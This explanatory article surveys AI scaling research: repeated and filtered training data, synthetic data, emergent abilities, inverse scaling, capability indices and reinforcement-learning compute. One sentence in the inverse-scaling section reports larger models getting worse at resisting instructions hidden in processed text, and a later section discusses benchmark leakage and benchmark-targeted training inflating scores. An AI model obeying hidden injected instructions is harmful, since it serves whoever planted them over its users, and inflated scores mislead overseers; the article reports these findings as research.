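Training on the same text four times is almost as good as training once on four times as much text. A model with 8.7 billion parameters that made four passes over 44 billion tokens finished with a loss only 0.5% higher than one that saw 178 billion tokens once. Scores on 19 language tasks did not differ significantly when smaller models repeated their data up to four times. Filling half of the training data with Python code did not hurt those scores either, so a developer could double the data with code and repeat it four times to get eight times as many useful tokens.

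The runs repeated the whole dataset evenly, so the results may not apply when only part of the data is repeated. The paper cites earlier work in which repeating just 0.1% of the data 100 times made a model significantly worse.

The formula also fails for heavy repetition. A network that sees the same passages too often overfits. It memorises them, so its loss on the training text keeps falling while its loss on new text rises. Muennighoff and colleagues saw this in runs of 44 epochs, but the loss their formula predicts can only level off. They expected that better training settings could prevent the overfitting.

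### Little text and ample compute

Kim and colleagues took up that suggestion. They limited themselves to 200 million tokens and asked how low the loss could go with unlimited compute. With standard settings, the loss eventually rose as they added epochs or parameters, and the best result was 3.75. They then raised weight decay, a setting that discourages memorising by pulling the parameters towards zero. The best value for the larger models was about 30 times the usual one. With it, the loss fell steadily as the network grew, towards a projected limit of 3.43. Ensembling, which means training several networks separately and averaging their predictions, lowered the projected limit to 3.17.

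By their estimate, the standard recipe would need 5.17 times as much text to match that. The estimate assumes infinitely many, infinitely large networks, but an ensemble they trained, of five networks with 1.4 billion parameters each, did as well as the standard recipe would with 3.75 times as much text. The standard recipe already repeated its data, so this gain comes on top of any from repetition. If a fivefold gain carried over to the largest models, public text would last about two years longer, assuming the amount used for training grows 2.4-fold a year. But that is a long extrapolation, because the largest dataset in the experiments had 1.6 billion tokens and Qwen3's had more than 20,000 times as many.

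*Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues, 2026) replaced the 2023 formula for repeated text. The new formula keeps the ordinary Chinchilla terms, counts repeated tokens as if they were new, and adds a penalty for overfitting. In its simplest form the penalty is P × R × N/U, where P is a fitted constant, R is the number of repeats, and N/U is the number of parameters per unique token. Unlike the 2023 formula, the new one can predict that loss will rise with more repetition.

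The two laws lead to opposite recommendations. Under the 2023 law from Muennighoff and colleagues, epochs should increase faster than parameters as compute grows, while the newer law favours larger models and fewer epochs. Lovelace and colleagues tested both with 500 million unique tokens and 2 × 10^19 FLOP. A model with 950 million parameters trained for seven passes, as the 2023 law recommends, reached a perplexity of 19.3. One with 2.2 billion parameters trained for three passes, as their own law recommends, reached 17.7. They attributed the disagreement to the 2023 paper's use of Chinchilla constants, which were fitted to DeepMind's runs instead of its own. Those constants explained 71% of the variation in the paper's single-pass runs, and refitted ones explained 99%. It remains a fair rule of thumb that data can be used for four passes with little loss, but the number of passes that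 is worthwhile depends on the size of the model.

*Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* (2026) reports that networks which send each token through only part of their parameters, as Qwen3 does, overfit more to repeated data than networks which use all their parameters for each token. In *Practical Scaling Laws*, Bryant (2026) derives a rule that shifts towards smaller datasets and more epochs as data becomes more expensive.

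### When filtering helps

Developers usually discard most of the web text they collect before training. DCLM-Baseline, a widely used public dataset, keeps 3.8 trillion tokens from a 240-trillion-token collection drawn from Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages. This filtering improves a model when compute is the constraint, because each training step uses better text, but when text is the constraint, it also leaves less to train on.

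Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, drew a random 670 million tokens from Common Crawl and made five filtered versions. They trained networks of several sizes on the raw text and on each filtered version for varying lengths of time. The smallest network, with 15 million parameters, did worse on the raw text than on text from any of the four looser filters, and more training seemed unlikely to change that. Networks with at least 330 million parameters did best on the raw text after enough training.

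Large networks even gained from documents whose words the researchers had shuffled. A shuffled sentence about the capital of France still puts "France" near "Paris", and a large network has enough capacity to learn from it without confusing it with normal prose. The researchers expect false statements in otherwise normal text to do real harm, but they found few in a small check of Common Crawl.

Filtering data still helps at today's scale. Mohri and colleagues project that the whole 240-trillion-token collection would become better training data than RefinedWeb, a filtered alternative, only at around 10^30 FLOP, some 2,000 times the compute of Grok 4. This estimate is rough because they extrapolated from samples of at most 10 billion tokens. *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* suggests that moderate filtering with some repetition is probably better than either raw text or a tiny, strictly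 filtered set.

### Data progress inside "algorithmic progress"

Researchers often estimate algorithmic progress by taking the total improvement in models and subtracting the part they credit to compute. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* warns that "algorithmic progress" may be a misnomer, because most of the remainder might come from better data.

One AI researcher argues this in an essay that splits progress into compute, algorithms and data. The main example is Qwen3, which is far more capable than Llama 2, an earlier Meta model, despite having nearly the same architecture and training setup. The researcher attributes the gap to Qwen3's datasets, which are bigger and, more importantly, much closer to the tasks that people test. Llama 2 trained mostly on ordinary web pages, with a little mathematics and code, and may well be better than Qwen3 on material that nobody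 tests, such as old forum posts and spam. Qwen3 trained on large quantities of model-written mathematics, code and exam-style questions.

The essay also points to spending on training data. Scale AI and Surge AI, two companies that prepare it, each take in about a billion dollars a year, mostly from the large AI laboratories. The laboratories also pay doctors, scientists and other experts to write questions and worked answers, and they buy copies of popular websites for models to practise on. Outsiders see little of this, and developers don't release large new models trained on old data for comparison, so it is easy to credit better algorithms or scale for gains that came from better data.

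The essay argues from experience and offers no measurements. The comparison of Qwen3 with Llama 2 doesn't isolate data quality, because Qwen3 also had more text. The essay allows for real algorithmic advances, chiefly reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, but adds that these depended on good data. The line between algorithms and data is also partly a matter of definition, since a program that picks out useful web pages is an algorithm but produces a dataset. And data aimed at particular tasks will raise benchmark scores more than it lowers the loss on general text, so the share of progress attributed to data depends on the measure.

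Progress could be slow if it relies on experts writing examples for one kind of work after another. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) considers the objection that AI would need millions of recorded examples of every job, which could take years or decades to collect. It concludes that data shortages would slow a rapid acceleration of AI progress but not stop it.

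### Old and new recipes on old and new data

The essay proposed settling the matter by training an old and a new design on old and new data, with the same compute. In September 2026 two researchers published a larger version of this experiment. For each year from 2019 to 2025 they chose one public dataset and one public model recipe, meaning a network design with its optimiser and training settings. The recipes ranged from GPT-2 to OLMo 2. The oldest dataset, OpenWebText, had about 9 billion tokens from pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. The newest, UltraFineWeb, came from crawls of the whole web, filtered by a classifier trained to predict which text improves a model.

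They trained combinations of these at five budgets from 10^17 to 10^19 FLOP and looked for the best split between parameters and tokens at each budget. Loss was no use for comparing models trained on different text, so they used OLMES, here a set of ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice. They then calculated the compute-equivalent gain, which is the compute the older version needs to reach a given score divided by the compute the newer one needs.

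| What changed from 2019 to 2025 | Compute-equivalent gain | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset | 12.0 | 1.51 |
| Model recipe | 3.7 | 1.24 |
| Both | about 15 | 1.57 |

Better data therefore gave more than three times the gain of better recipes. The gain from data probably came from better text, and hardly at all from the greater size of the newer datasets. At 20 tokens per parameter, even the largest runs needed only about 6 billion tokens, fewer than OpenWebText contains.

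The researchers also tested every combination of seven recipes and seven datasets at 3.16 × 10^18 FLOP. A statistical model that adds one number for the recipe and one for the dataset explained 88% of the variance in scores. The other 12% includes noise and interactions between recipe and dataset. They concluded that improvements from recipes and datasets are mostly independent, so a new dataset helps an old recipe about as much as it helps a new recipe.

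The compute figures are less consistent. If the gains from data and recipes were independent, they should multiply to about 44, but the table's joint figure, compounded from the measured yearly gain for both together, is only about 15 over six years. The experiment is good evidence that data mattered more than recipes at this scale, but weaker evidence for any exact ratio.

The paper acknowledges its limits. Its largest training run used one fifty-millionth of Grok 4's compute, and small networks benefit most from careful data selection because they have little capacity to waste, which agrees with what Mohri and colleagues found. The tests also used easy questions in English, which favour some datasets over others. The Pile, which includes patents, court opinions and computer code, scored below the older OpenWebText but might do better on other tests.

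More importantly, a comparison at equal, tiny compute budgets misses what may be the main value of work on models. Many changes since 2019 keep training stable as networks grow or let long runs fit into memory. They allow developers to use far more compute but do little for a run of 10^19 FLOP. The experiment also left out synthetic data, expert-written examples and new sources of text. Most of its datasets were selected from the same source, Common Crawl, and better selection from a fixed stock of text can help only so much.

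### Text written by models

Synthetic data, which is text that a model has generated, is plentiful. OpenAI's models alone reportedly produced 100 billion words a day in 2024, or 36.5 trillion a year. Whether synthetic data improves training depends on how developers use it.

Repeatedly training a model on its own output can ruin it. Generated text contains too few rare words, facts and styles, and a model trained on it produces even fewer. After several rounds, the output becomes uniform and unrealistic. Villalobos and colleagues cite experiments that found this decline, others in which training on synthetic data brought diminishing or negative returns, and evidence that mixing in human text reduces the damage.

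Kim and colleagues measured a clear gain from training on a mixture of real and generated text. They used distillation, in which one model learns from another's outputs. An ensemble of eight networks, trained on 200 million tokens of real text, generated new text without any prompt. A new network with 300 million parameters, the student, then trained on both the real and the generated text. The ensemble's loss was 3.32 and the student's was 3.36, while the best single network of that size without distillation reached 3.57. The student kept 83% of the ensemble's advantage over that network and needed an eighth of the ensemble's compute to run.

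More surprisingly, a single network with 300 million parameters could train a student of the same size that outperformed it, without any new human text. The paper cites a theory that separately trained networks learn different useful features from the same data, so a student combines its teacher's features with those it learns on its own. On this account, distillation extracts more from the existing text but cannot supply facts that the text lacks.

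Synthetic data can add something new when a computer can check it. A model can attempt a math problem many times, a program can test the answers, and only the correct ones go into the training data. DeepMind's AlphaGeometry learned to solve geometry problems entirely from synthetic examples, and its game-playing program AlphaZero learned by self-play. There is no comparable test for an essay or advice. Villalobos and colleagues considered it unclear whether these successes would carry over to ordinary language.

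## From lower loss to better performance on tasks

People use language models to answer questions, write programs and solve problems, so a fall in loss matters only if the model gets better at these tasks. It usually does, but task performance tracks loss less closely than loss tracks compute, and it is much harder to predict.

One reason is that pretraining loss is an average over every token in the test text, while only a few tokens matter for any particular task. Suppose one token in 10,000 is the answer to a sum, and a model's probability for the right answer rises from 0.1 to 0.9. The model has learned to do sums, but its average loss falls by only 0.0002. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, add that a test question may resemble nothing in the training text. The loss on its answer can then depend on things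 the average loss does not capture, such as model size.

### How a smooth fall in loss becomes a jump in scores

The scoring rule also affects how much measured performance improves. Suppose a task has ten independent steps, the model gets each one right with probability p, and only a fully correct answer counts. The model then succeeds with probability p^10, so raising p from 0.8 to 0.95 lifts its success rate from 11% to 60%.

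Since p is e to the power of minus the loss on a step, we can calculate the score from the loss. In this invented example, the loss halves from each row to the next.

| Loss per step | Chance of getting one step right | Chance of getting all ten right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 45% | 0.03% |
| 0.4 | 67% | 2% |
| 0.2 | 82% | 14% |
| 0.1 | 90% | 37% |
| 0.05 | 95% | 61% |
| 0.025 | 98% | 78% |

If the loss follows a power law, each halving of the loss takes the same multiple of compute. But the score stays near zero for a while, climbs steeply and then flattens as it approaches 100%. On a 100-question test, the first model would almost certainly score zero, even though it gets nearly half of the individual steps right.

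Multiple-choice tests also distort progress. A model usually gets the point if it gives the right option more probability than any other. If a wrong option stays at 0.35, raising the right option from 0.20 to 0.30 doesn't change the score, but raising it slightly above 0.35 can add the full point. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024) attributes the unpredictability of scores on these tests to the probability that models put on wrong options, which a forecast of the loss on the right answer doesn't include.

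### The dispute over emergent abilities

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that extrapolating the smaller models' scores would not predict it. In one example, GPT-3 models scored close to zero on simple arithmetic until training compute reached about 2 × 10^22 FLOP. On MMLU, models trained with 10^22 FLOP or less did no better than guessing, while some trained with 30 to 50 times as much compute did far better.

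GPT-3 and Chinchilla both failed to beat chance on a test called Word in Context. GPT-3's developers suspected that its network design or training objective was the cause. But PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters and 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP of training compute, later beat chance without the redesign they had suggested. Such cases worried safety researchers because a dangerous ability might appear with just as little warning.

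Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, replied that the jumps came mostly from the scoring, as in the ten-step example. They tested this on GPT-3 models of four sizes, using multiplication of two-digit numbers and addition of four-digit numbers. When they counted how many digits were wrong, instead of requiring the whole answer to be right, the same outputs improved smoothly. When they kept the strict rule but added many more test questions, even the small models scored slightly above chance.

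"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" examined abilities that other researchers had labelled as emergent on the BIG-bench benchmark. More than 92% of these cases used one of two all-or-nothing scores, exact match or multiple choice. For Google's LaMDA model, the sudden jumps in performance disappeared under the Brier score, which measures the squared error in the probabilities a model gives to the options.

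The arithmetic experiment is convincing because only the scoring changed. The Brier score is weaker evidence, because a model can improve it without learning any answers. On questions with four options, a model that puts all its probability on a random option is right a quarter of the time and has an average Brier score of 1.5 (lower is better). A model that gives each option 25% is right equally often but has a score of 0.75.

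Du and colleagues trained models with 1.5 billion, 6 billion and 32 billion parameters on the same mixture of text and tested them every 43 billion tokens. On eight of twelve tasks, scores rose steadily as loss fell. On the other four, which were MMLU, a Chinese exam set and two versions of a set of school maths problems, every model performed at chance until its loss fell to about 2.2, then improved. The probability of the correct option showed the same threshold on the two exam sets, even though it is a continuous measure. Du and colleagues therefore proposed defining emergence by loss instead of model size.

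A survey called *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) also disputes the mirage argument. It lists tasks on which performance still jumps under other metrics, including modular arithmetic and translation from French to English. It objects, too, to the formula that Schaeffer and colleagues used to detect jumps. Scores of 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% from four models of increasing size would fall below the formula's cut-off, though most people would call the last step a jump.

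Luck may explain some of the remaining jumps. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025), networks that learned addition from different random starting points fell into two clusters, even on a continuous measure of error. If larger networks are only more likely to land in the better cluster, the average result changes gradually with size, but a laboratory that trains one model of each size would see a sudden jump.

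The two sides disagreed less than their titles suggest. Wei and colleagues had already warned that exact-match scoring could hide gradual progress. On six BIG-bench tasks, they had found that the loss improved while scores were still at chance, but this did not tell them when the scores would rise. As of October 2026, *Agentic Large Language Models* still presents the suddenness of emergent abilities as contested. Schaeffer and colleagues showed that many jumps are products of the scoring rule, but a rule that gives partial credit is little help to someone who needs the whole answer, since a program with one wrong line may not run.

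### Predicting GPT-4's coding scores

Developers can sometimes predict task scores in advance. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes a forecast of how often GPT-4 would write correct programs for HumanEval, a set of short Python exercises. The team used smaller models with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute and estimated how often each one solved each problem. It then fitted a power law to the logarithm of these pass rates:

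−(average of log pass rate) = α × C^(−k)

Here C is training compute, and α and k are constants. Taking the logarithm undoes the distortion in the ten-step example, because the logarithm of p^10 is ten times the logarithm of p. The logarithm of the S-shaped score is therefore proportional to the loss.

OpenAI left out the 15 hardest problems, sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty, and recorded its predictions for GPT-4 before training ended. The report shows a very accurate prediction for the third-easiest group. Most of the other predictions were almost as accurate, but GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group.

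This is good evidence that task forecasts can work, but only where small models already have some success. The team could not fit a curve to problems that its small models almost never solved, and those are the problems where an ability might emerge. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) later found a similar power law for the logarithm of accuracy on several popular benchmarks, as long as the ratio of tokens to parameters stays fixed.

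OpenAI also named a task, Hindsight Neglect, on which extrapolating from smaller models would have given the wrong prediction. The model must judge whether a bet was worth taking, given its odds. In the prompt's examples, every good bet wins and every bad bet loses, but in the final question a good bet loses or a bad bet wins. Among the smaller models, performance fell as size increased, but GPT-4 reversed the trend.

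### Tasks on which larger models do worse

Hindsight Neglect came from a public contest for tasks on which larger models perform worse, a pattern called inverse scaling. McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues (2023), in *Inverse Scaling*, report that they received 99 entries and awarded eleven third prizes, but no first or second prizes. They tested models trained with between 10^18 and 10^23 FLOP. The winning tasks were easy for people, who agreed with the official answers at least 98% of the time.

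In one task the model had to repeat a sentence exactly, including a spelling mistake. Larger models corrected the mistake more often, presumably because they had learned more firmly what normal text looks like. Another task added "not" to ordinary questions, so a model that could answer the original question but overlooked the "not" would get the new one wrong. The organisers attributed other failures to flawed reasoning copied from human text and to misleading examples in the prompt.

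Many of these trends reversed with more scale. *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (Wei, Kim and colleagues, 2022) tested the eleven tasks on PaLM, which had about five times as much training compute as any model in the contest. Only four tasks still showed inverse scaling. On six, performance fell and then rose, and on one it improved throughout. With one worked example in the prompt, none of those four tasks showed a steady decline.

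They suggested, without testing it, that medium-sized models are just capable enough to do an easier, distracting task instead of the intended one, while large models can ignore the distraction. On several of the tasks, PaLM's largest version was still close to chance or no better than its smallest. McKenzie and colleagues also found the opposite reversal, in which larger models first improved and then got worse at resisting instructions hidden in the text they were processing. Extrapolating from small models can therefore mispredict whether performance will improve or decline with scale, as well as how quickly.

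### Same loss, different scores

Two models trained on the same text often perform almost equally well if they have the same loss. In the experiments by Du and colleagues, the results from all three model sizes fell on the same curve of performance against loss for each task. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) also found a single curve across model sizes and several ways of stretching a limited dataset. On hard tasks its small models scored near chance, so it measured the probability they gave to the correct answer instead.

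This pattern doesn't hold when the training text changes. *LLMs on the Line* (Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues, 2025) found that the pretraining data determined how a model's loss on one text related to its loss on other texts and tasks. Model size, training settings and even large differences in network design mattered little. Comparing the losses of models from different companies is therefore a poor way to judge which is more useful.

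The text used to measure loss can change which training dataset looks better. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) compared how well models trained on two datasets, C4 and RedPajama, answered questions at a given loss. RedPajama looked better with loss measured on C4, but C4 looked better with loss measured on computer code.

Models trained on the same text can perform differently on tasks even when their losses are almost the same. In *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream*, Liu, Xie and colleagues (2022) trained networks on simplified artificial text until their loss was close to the minimum. Larger networks did better on later tasks than smaller ones with almost the same loss, and scores kept rising with further training after the loss had stopped falling. Models of real text are much further from their minimum loss, so this effect may matter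 less in practice.

In *Optimal Sparsity of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models for Reasoning Tasks*, Nakamura, Ishikawa and colleagues (2025) trained networks on 125 billion tokens of ordinary and technical text. Like Qwen3, each network used only a few of its many "experts", or subnetworks, for any one token. Adding experts without using more of them per token lowered the loss and raised scores on trivia and common-sense questions. Scores on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, rose only up to a point, after which they could worsen as the loss fell further. At the same loss, models that used more computation per token reasoned better. Neither reinforcement learning after pretraining nor extra computation when answering removed this gap.

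In networks of this kind, adding parameters that most tokens never use may be the way to lower the loss with the least compute, but it helps a model store facts more than it helps it reason. *Parameters vs FLOPs* (2025) found that loss and task error were closely linked in such networks overall, but that on some tasks, models that used a smaller share of their parameters did worse than others with a similar loss.

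### How often task scaling laws fit

Lourie, Hu and Cho also re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study that had reported reliable links between loss and task scores. Scores improved smoothly and predictably on only 18 of them (39%). On the others, scores got worse, rose and fell, jumped, varied too much to show a clear curve, or showed no trend.

The 39% comes from one set of models and tasks, so it is not a general success rate. Scores on CommonsenseQA rose and fell in that study but followed a clean curve in a second study that used different answer choices. Scores on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, seemed to show no trend in the second study only because that study's models covered too narrow a range of losses. Some of the irregularity therefore comes from noise or the test's format, but a developer forecasting performance on a particular task faces those problems too.

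Better forecasting methods make task scores somewhat more predictable. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) used a neural network to predict scores from a model's earlier accuracy and its losses on individual tokens, instead of its average loss. The network's mean error on 66 tasks was 1.99%, compared with 3.56% for fitted S-curves.

Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, blame some of the trouble on badly tuned small models. They could not see a scaling law even for loss when they tried only four combinations of training settings per model size, but they obtained an accurate one with 256. They treat models with the same pretraining data and the same loss as equally capable, even when nobody can predict what those capabilities will be. This rule is useful for comparing similar networks, though the maths results of Nakamura and colleagues are an exception.

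### Combining many benchmarks into one scale

Averaging over many tasks smooths out much of the irregularity. In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) collected the benchmark scores of 77 published models from 21 families, each a set of models of different sizes built in the same way. They used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of scores that captures the most variation between models, then another that captures the most of what remains, and so on.

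The first sum alone explained nearly 80% of the variation, and three together explained about 97%. The first was roughly general ability, the second emphasised maths and coding, and the third mainly reflected programming. Within each family, general ability rose in a straight line with the logarithm of compute:

S = θ × log C + ν

S is the ability score, C is training compute, and θ and ν differ between model families. A family with better data or methods gets more ability from the same compute. An S-shaped curve then converts ability into the score on a particular task.

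Because the method uses every model family at once, it has many more data points on the steep part of each curve. Ruan and colleagues could predict some supposedly emergent abilities from models weaker than the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. They also predicted GPT-4's scores on tasks that require a series of actions, with a curve fitted only to models weaker than GPT-3.5. But that prediction also used GPT-4's own results on simpler benchmarks, so it shows that abilities rise together but does not tell a developer how capable the next model will be.

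The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) uses a related method that covers older and newer models, even if they never took the same test. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe how it works. They give each model a capability C, each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope α, and assume that

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D))).

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. The slope sets how quickly scores rise with capability around that point. The paper gives GPT-4 a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 a capability of 2.65. On a hypothetical benchmark with a difficulty of 2 and a slope of 3, GPT-4 would score 23% and GPT-5 would score 88%.

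Ho and colleagues started from 1,324 scores, covering 179 models and 38 benchmarks, and searched for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduced the scores. They left out models with results on fewer than four benchmarks. Because some models were tested on both older and newer benchmarks, the fit can place models tested only on easy benchmarks on the same scale as models tested only on hard ones. The fit doesn't use training compute or release dates, so researchers can use the results to study how capability relates to either.

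The scale's zero and unit are arbitrary. The paper sets the difficulty of one benchmark, WinoGrande, to 0 and its slope to 1, and Epoch AI rescales the numbers for its published index. A model with a capability of 3.2 is therefore not twice as capable as one with 1.6.

### Whether equal steps are equal gains

On this scale the best models improved by about 0.55 units a year, which is also roughly the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. How steady this progress looks depends on the S-curve, which determines the spacing between models. On a benchmark with a slope of 1, the formula assumes that a rise from 50% to 73% and a rise from 88% to 95% are equal gains in ability, of one unit each. A different curve could keep the models in the same order but space them differently.

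Another measure spaces them differently. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled human takes on tasks that the model completes half the time. Ho and colleagues found that the logarithm of the time horizon rises linearly with capability (R² = 0.85). By their formula, a gain of 0.55 units in capability multiplies the time horizon by 7.6. Progress that is linear on the capability scale is therefore exponential in time horizon, and we cannot tell from the benchmark scores which scale better matches real ability.

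The order of the models is more reliable than the distances between them, but the order still depends on which benchmarks go into the fit. Claude models did better than their overall capability predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and worse on GeoBench, which uses images. Google's Gemini models showed the opposite pattern, so an index with more coding tests would favour Claude. The tests already lean towards maths and reasoning, and splitting one benchmark into two would double its weight without adding information.

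A saturated benchmark, on which most new models score close to the maximum, is nearly useless for telling them apart. Faulty questions can also keep every model below 100%, and the formula may then underestimate the models' ability. The index therefore has to rely on newer benchmarks, but few models do well on those at first. Ho and colleagues think their method probably overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks for this reason.

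Test questions that leak into a model's training data raise its scores without a matching gain in ability. OpenAI found that parts of BIG-bench had accidentally entered GPT-4's training data, so it dropped that benchmark from its results. For exams, it removed the questions that had appeared in the training data, scored the exam again and reported the lower of the two scores. Outsiders cannot make such checks on a model whose training data is secret. They may notice a leak that affects one benchmark because the model's score there is unusually high compared with its other scores, but leaks across many benchmarks would look like higher capability.

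Training aimed at a benchmark is harder to judge, because practice can teach real skills. OpenAI deliberately included some of GSM8K's practice problems in GPT-4's pretraining data, and GPT-4 scored 92% on the test problems, compared with 57% for GPT-3.5. Part of that gain may come from better general mathematical ability and part from familiarity with GSM8K's style of question. An index that combines many benchmarks can reveal when a developer trains for just one, because its model will score unusually well on that benchmark. If every developer trains for all the popular benchmarks, the scores rise together and the index counts the whole rise as capability.

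## Compute spent on reinforcement learning and on answering

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which it made by further training the network behind DeepSeek-V3, released less than a month earlier. The two models share their pretraining, so the formula C = 6ND gives the same compute for both. But V3 scores 133.1 on the Epoch Capabilities Index and R1 scores 139.7, according to Epoch AI's *ECI frontier trend* (2026). Before reasoning models arrived, the best models took about a year to improve by that much.

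Pretraining compute does not account for two things that set R1 apart. DeepSeek trained it with much more reinforcement learning (RL), and it wrote out long reasoning before each answer, which takes extra compute every time someone uses it. Developers had good reason to expand both, since pretraining brings diminishing returns and RL still used little compute. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) reports that DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an experimental forerunner of R1, used 100,000 GPU-hours of RL, or 3.75% of its pretraining compute. OpenAI then used more than ten times as much RL compute for o3 as for o1, and xAI made a similar increase from Grok 3 to Grok 4.

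### How reinforcement learning uses compute

This kind of RL needs tasks whose answers a program can check, such as maths problems with a numerical answer or code that must pass a set of tests. In the experiments by Khatri and colleagues, one cycle of training went roughly like this:

1. The model receives 48 maths problems and writes 16 separate attempts at each. An attempt can contain up to 12,288 tokens of reasoning and 2,048 tokens of solution.
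2. A program checks each final answer and scores the attempt, for example 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong.
3. For each problem, the computer subtracts the average score from the score of each attempt. If 4 of the 16 are right, the average is 0.25, so each right attempt gets +0.75 and each wrong one gets −0.25.
4. The computer adjusts the parameters to make the tokens in the positive attempts more probable and the tokens in the negative ones less probable.

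Nobody shows the model how to solve the problem. Training strengthens whatever reasoning happened to work.

Reinforcement learning takes more compute per token because the model has to generate its own training text. Generating a token takes a forward pass of about 2N operations, and training on it takes the usual 6N, for a total of about 8N. This total understates the load on hardware, because the model must generate the tokens of a passage one after another, which uses the chips less efficiently than training on them all at once. Khatri and colleagues used some GPUs only to generate attempts and others for training.

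All this computation produces very little feedback. A full-length attempt of 14,336 tokens gets a single pass-or-fail score, which carries at most one bit of information. If the model solves a problem only 1% of the time, an attempt yields 0.08 bits on average, because the result is nearly always the same. Pretraining provides the right answer for every token, so at a loss of about 2 nats per token, roughly Chinchilla's, 14,336 tokens carry some 40,000 bits. Ord similarly estimates in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* (2025) that RL gets less than a ten-thousandth as much information per FLOP as pretraining. The gap in usefulness is smaller, because most of the 40,000 bits concern details of wording, while the RL score depends on whether the reasoning worked.

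If all 16 attempts at a problem are right, or all are wrong, subtracting the average leaves only zeros and the model learns nothing. RL therefore needs a steady supply of problems that the model sometimes solves. In May 2025, Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025) named the shortage of useful tasks as the main limit on RL at that time. (Redwood Research is an AI safety organisation.)

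### The S-shaped curve

Khatri and colleagues spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours studying how performance grows with RL compute. Most of their experiments used a model with 8 billion parameters and a set of about 53,000 maths problems, of which they held back 1,000 for testing. They fitted the results with

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B).

R is the share of attempts at the test problems that succeed after C units of RL compute, and R₀ is the share at the start. A is the ceiling that R approaches, C_mid is the compute that gives half of the possible gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. The researchers chose an S-curve because a success rate cannot exceed 100% and because it fitted more reliably than a power law. For their final recipe, B was about 2, which gives these values:

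| RL compute, as a multiple of C_mid | Share of the possible gain |
|---|---|
| 0.25 | 6% |
| 0.5 | 20% |
| 1 | 50% |
| 2 | 80% |
| 4 | 94% |
| 8 | 98% |

With the same model and problems, more RL compute soon stops improving performance, and the developer has to raise the performance ceiling, for example by using a larger model. Meta's Llama 4 Scout, which has 17 billion active parameters, overtook the 8-billion-parameter model with a sixth of its RL compute. So the gains from RL partly depend on the scale of the pretrained model. Longer reasoning and more problems per batch also raised the ceiling, but both slowed progress at first, so a developer who compared only short runs would have rejected them.

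The GPUs that generate attempts and the GPUs that train on them calculate slightly different probabilities for the same token. Computing the network's last layer more precisely reduced this mismatch and raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. Other technical choices, such as how to keep GPUs from sitting idle and how to scale the scores, mainly affected speed.

Improvements that raise the ceiling can't be sharply separated from those that increase speed. When Khatri and colleagues removed one improvement at a time from their final recipe, the ceiling hardly changed, even without the extra precision, and most of the altered recipes were just slower. A change that greatly improves a weak recipe may therefore add little to a good one.

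They also fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run and accurately predicted the next 50,000. This is useful for RL, where forecasting had been mostly guesswork, but it extends the data only twofold, while OpenAI's forecast of GPT-4's loss extended its data at least 10,000-fold. The test problems also came from the same collection as the training problems, so a developer cannot use the fit to predict how far the skill will carry over to other work.

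### Spending compute on answers

For a model with N parameters, inference takes about 2N operations per token, and pretraining on D tokens takes about 6ND. Inference compute therefore matches pretraining compute once the model has processed three times as many tokens as it was trained on. A popular model can reach that point quickly, and sooner if it reasons at length.

Longer reasoning lets a model work through a problem in steps, check the result and start again if it is wrong. Another way to use inference compute is to make many attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^n. With p = 10%, ten attempts give a 65% chance and thirty give 96%. In practice the gain is often smaller, because attempts by one model tend to fail for the same reasons and a person or program has to pick out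 the right answer.

The best-known evidence on both uses of compute comes from OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs*, which introduced o1 in September 2024. It plots o1's accuracy on AIME, a mathematics contest for strong high-school students, against RL compute in one chart and inference compute in another. Accuracy rises in both charts, and the points lie close to a straight line.

The compute axes are logarithmic, so equal steps along them multiply compute by the same factor. On the inference chart, accuracy rises from about 20% to 80% as compute grows 100-fold, or about 30 percentage points for each tenfold increase. On a linear axis, the same points would form a curve that climbs steeply and then flattens.

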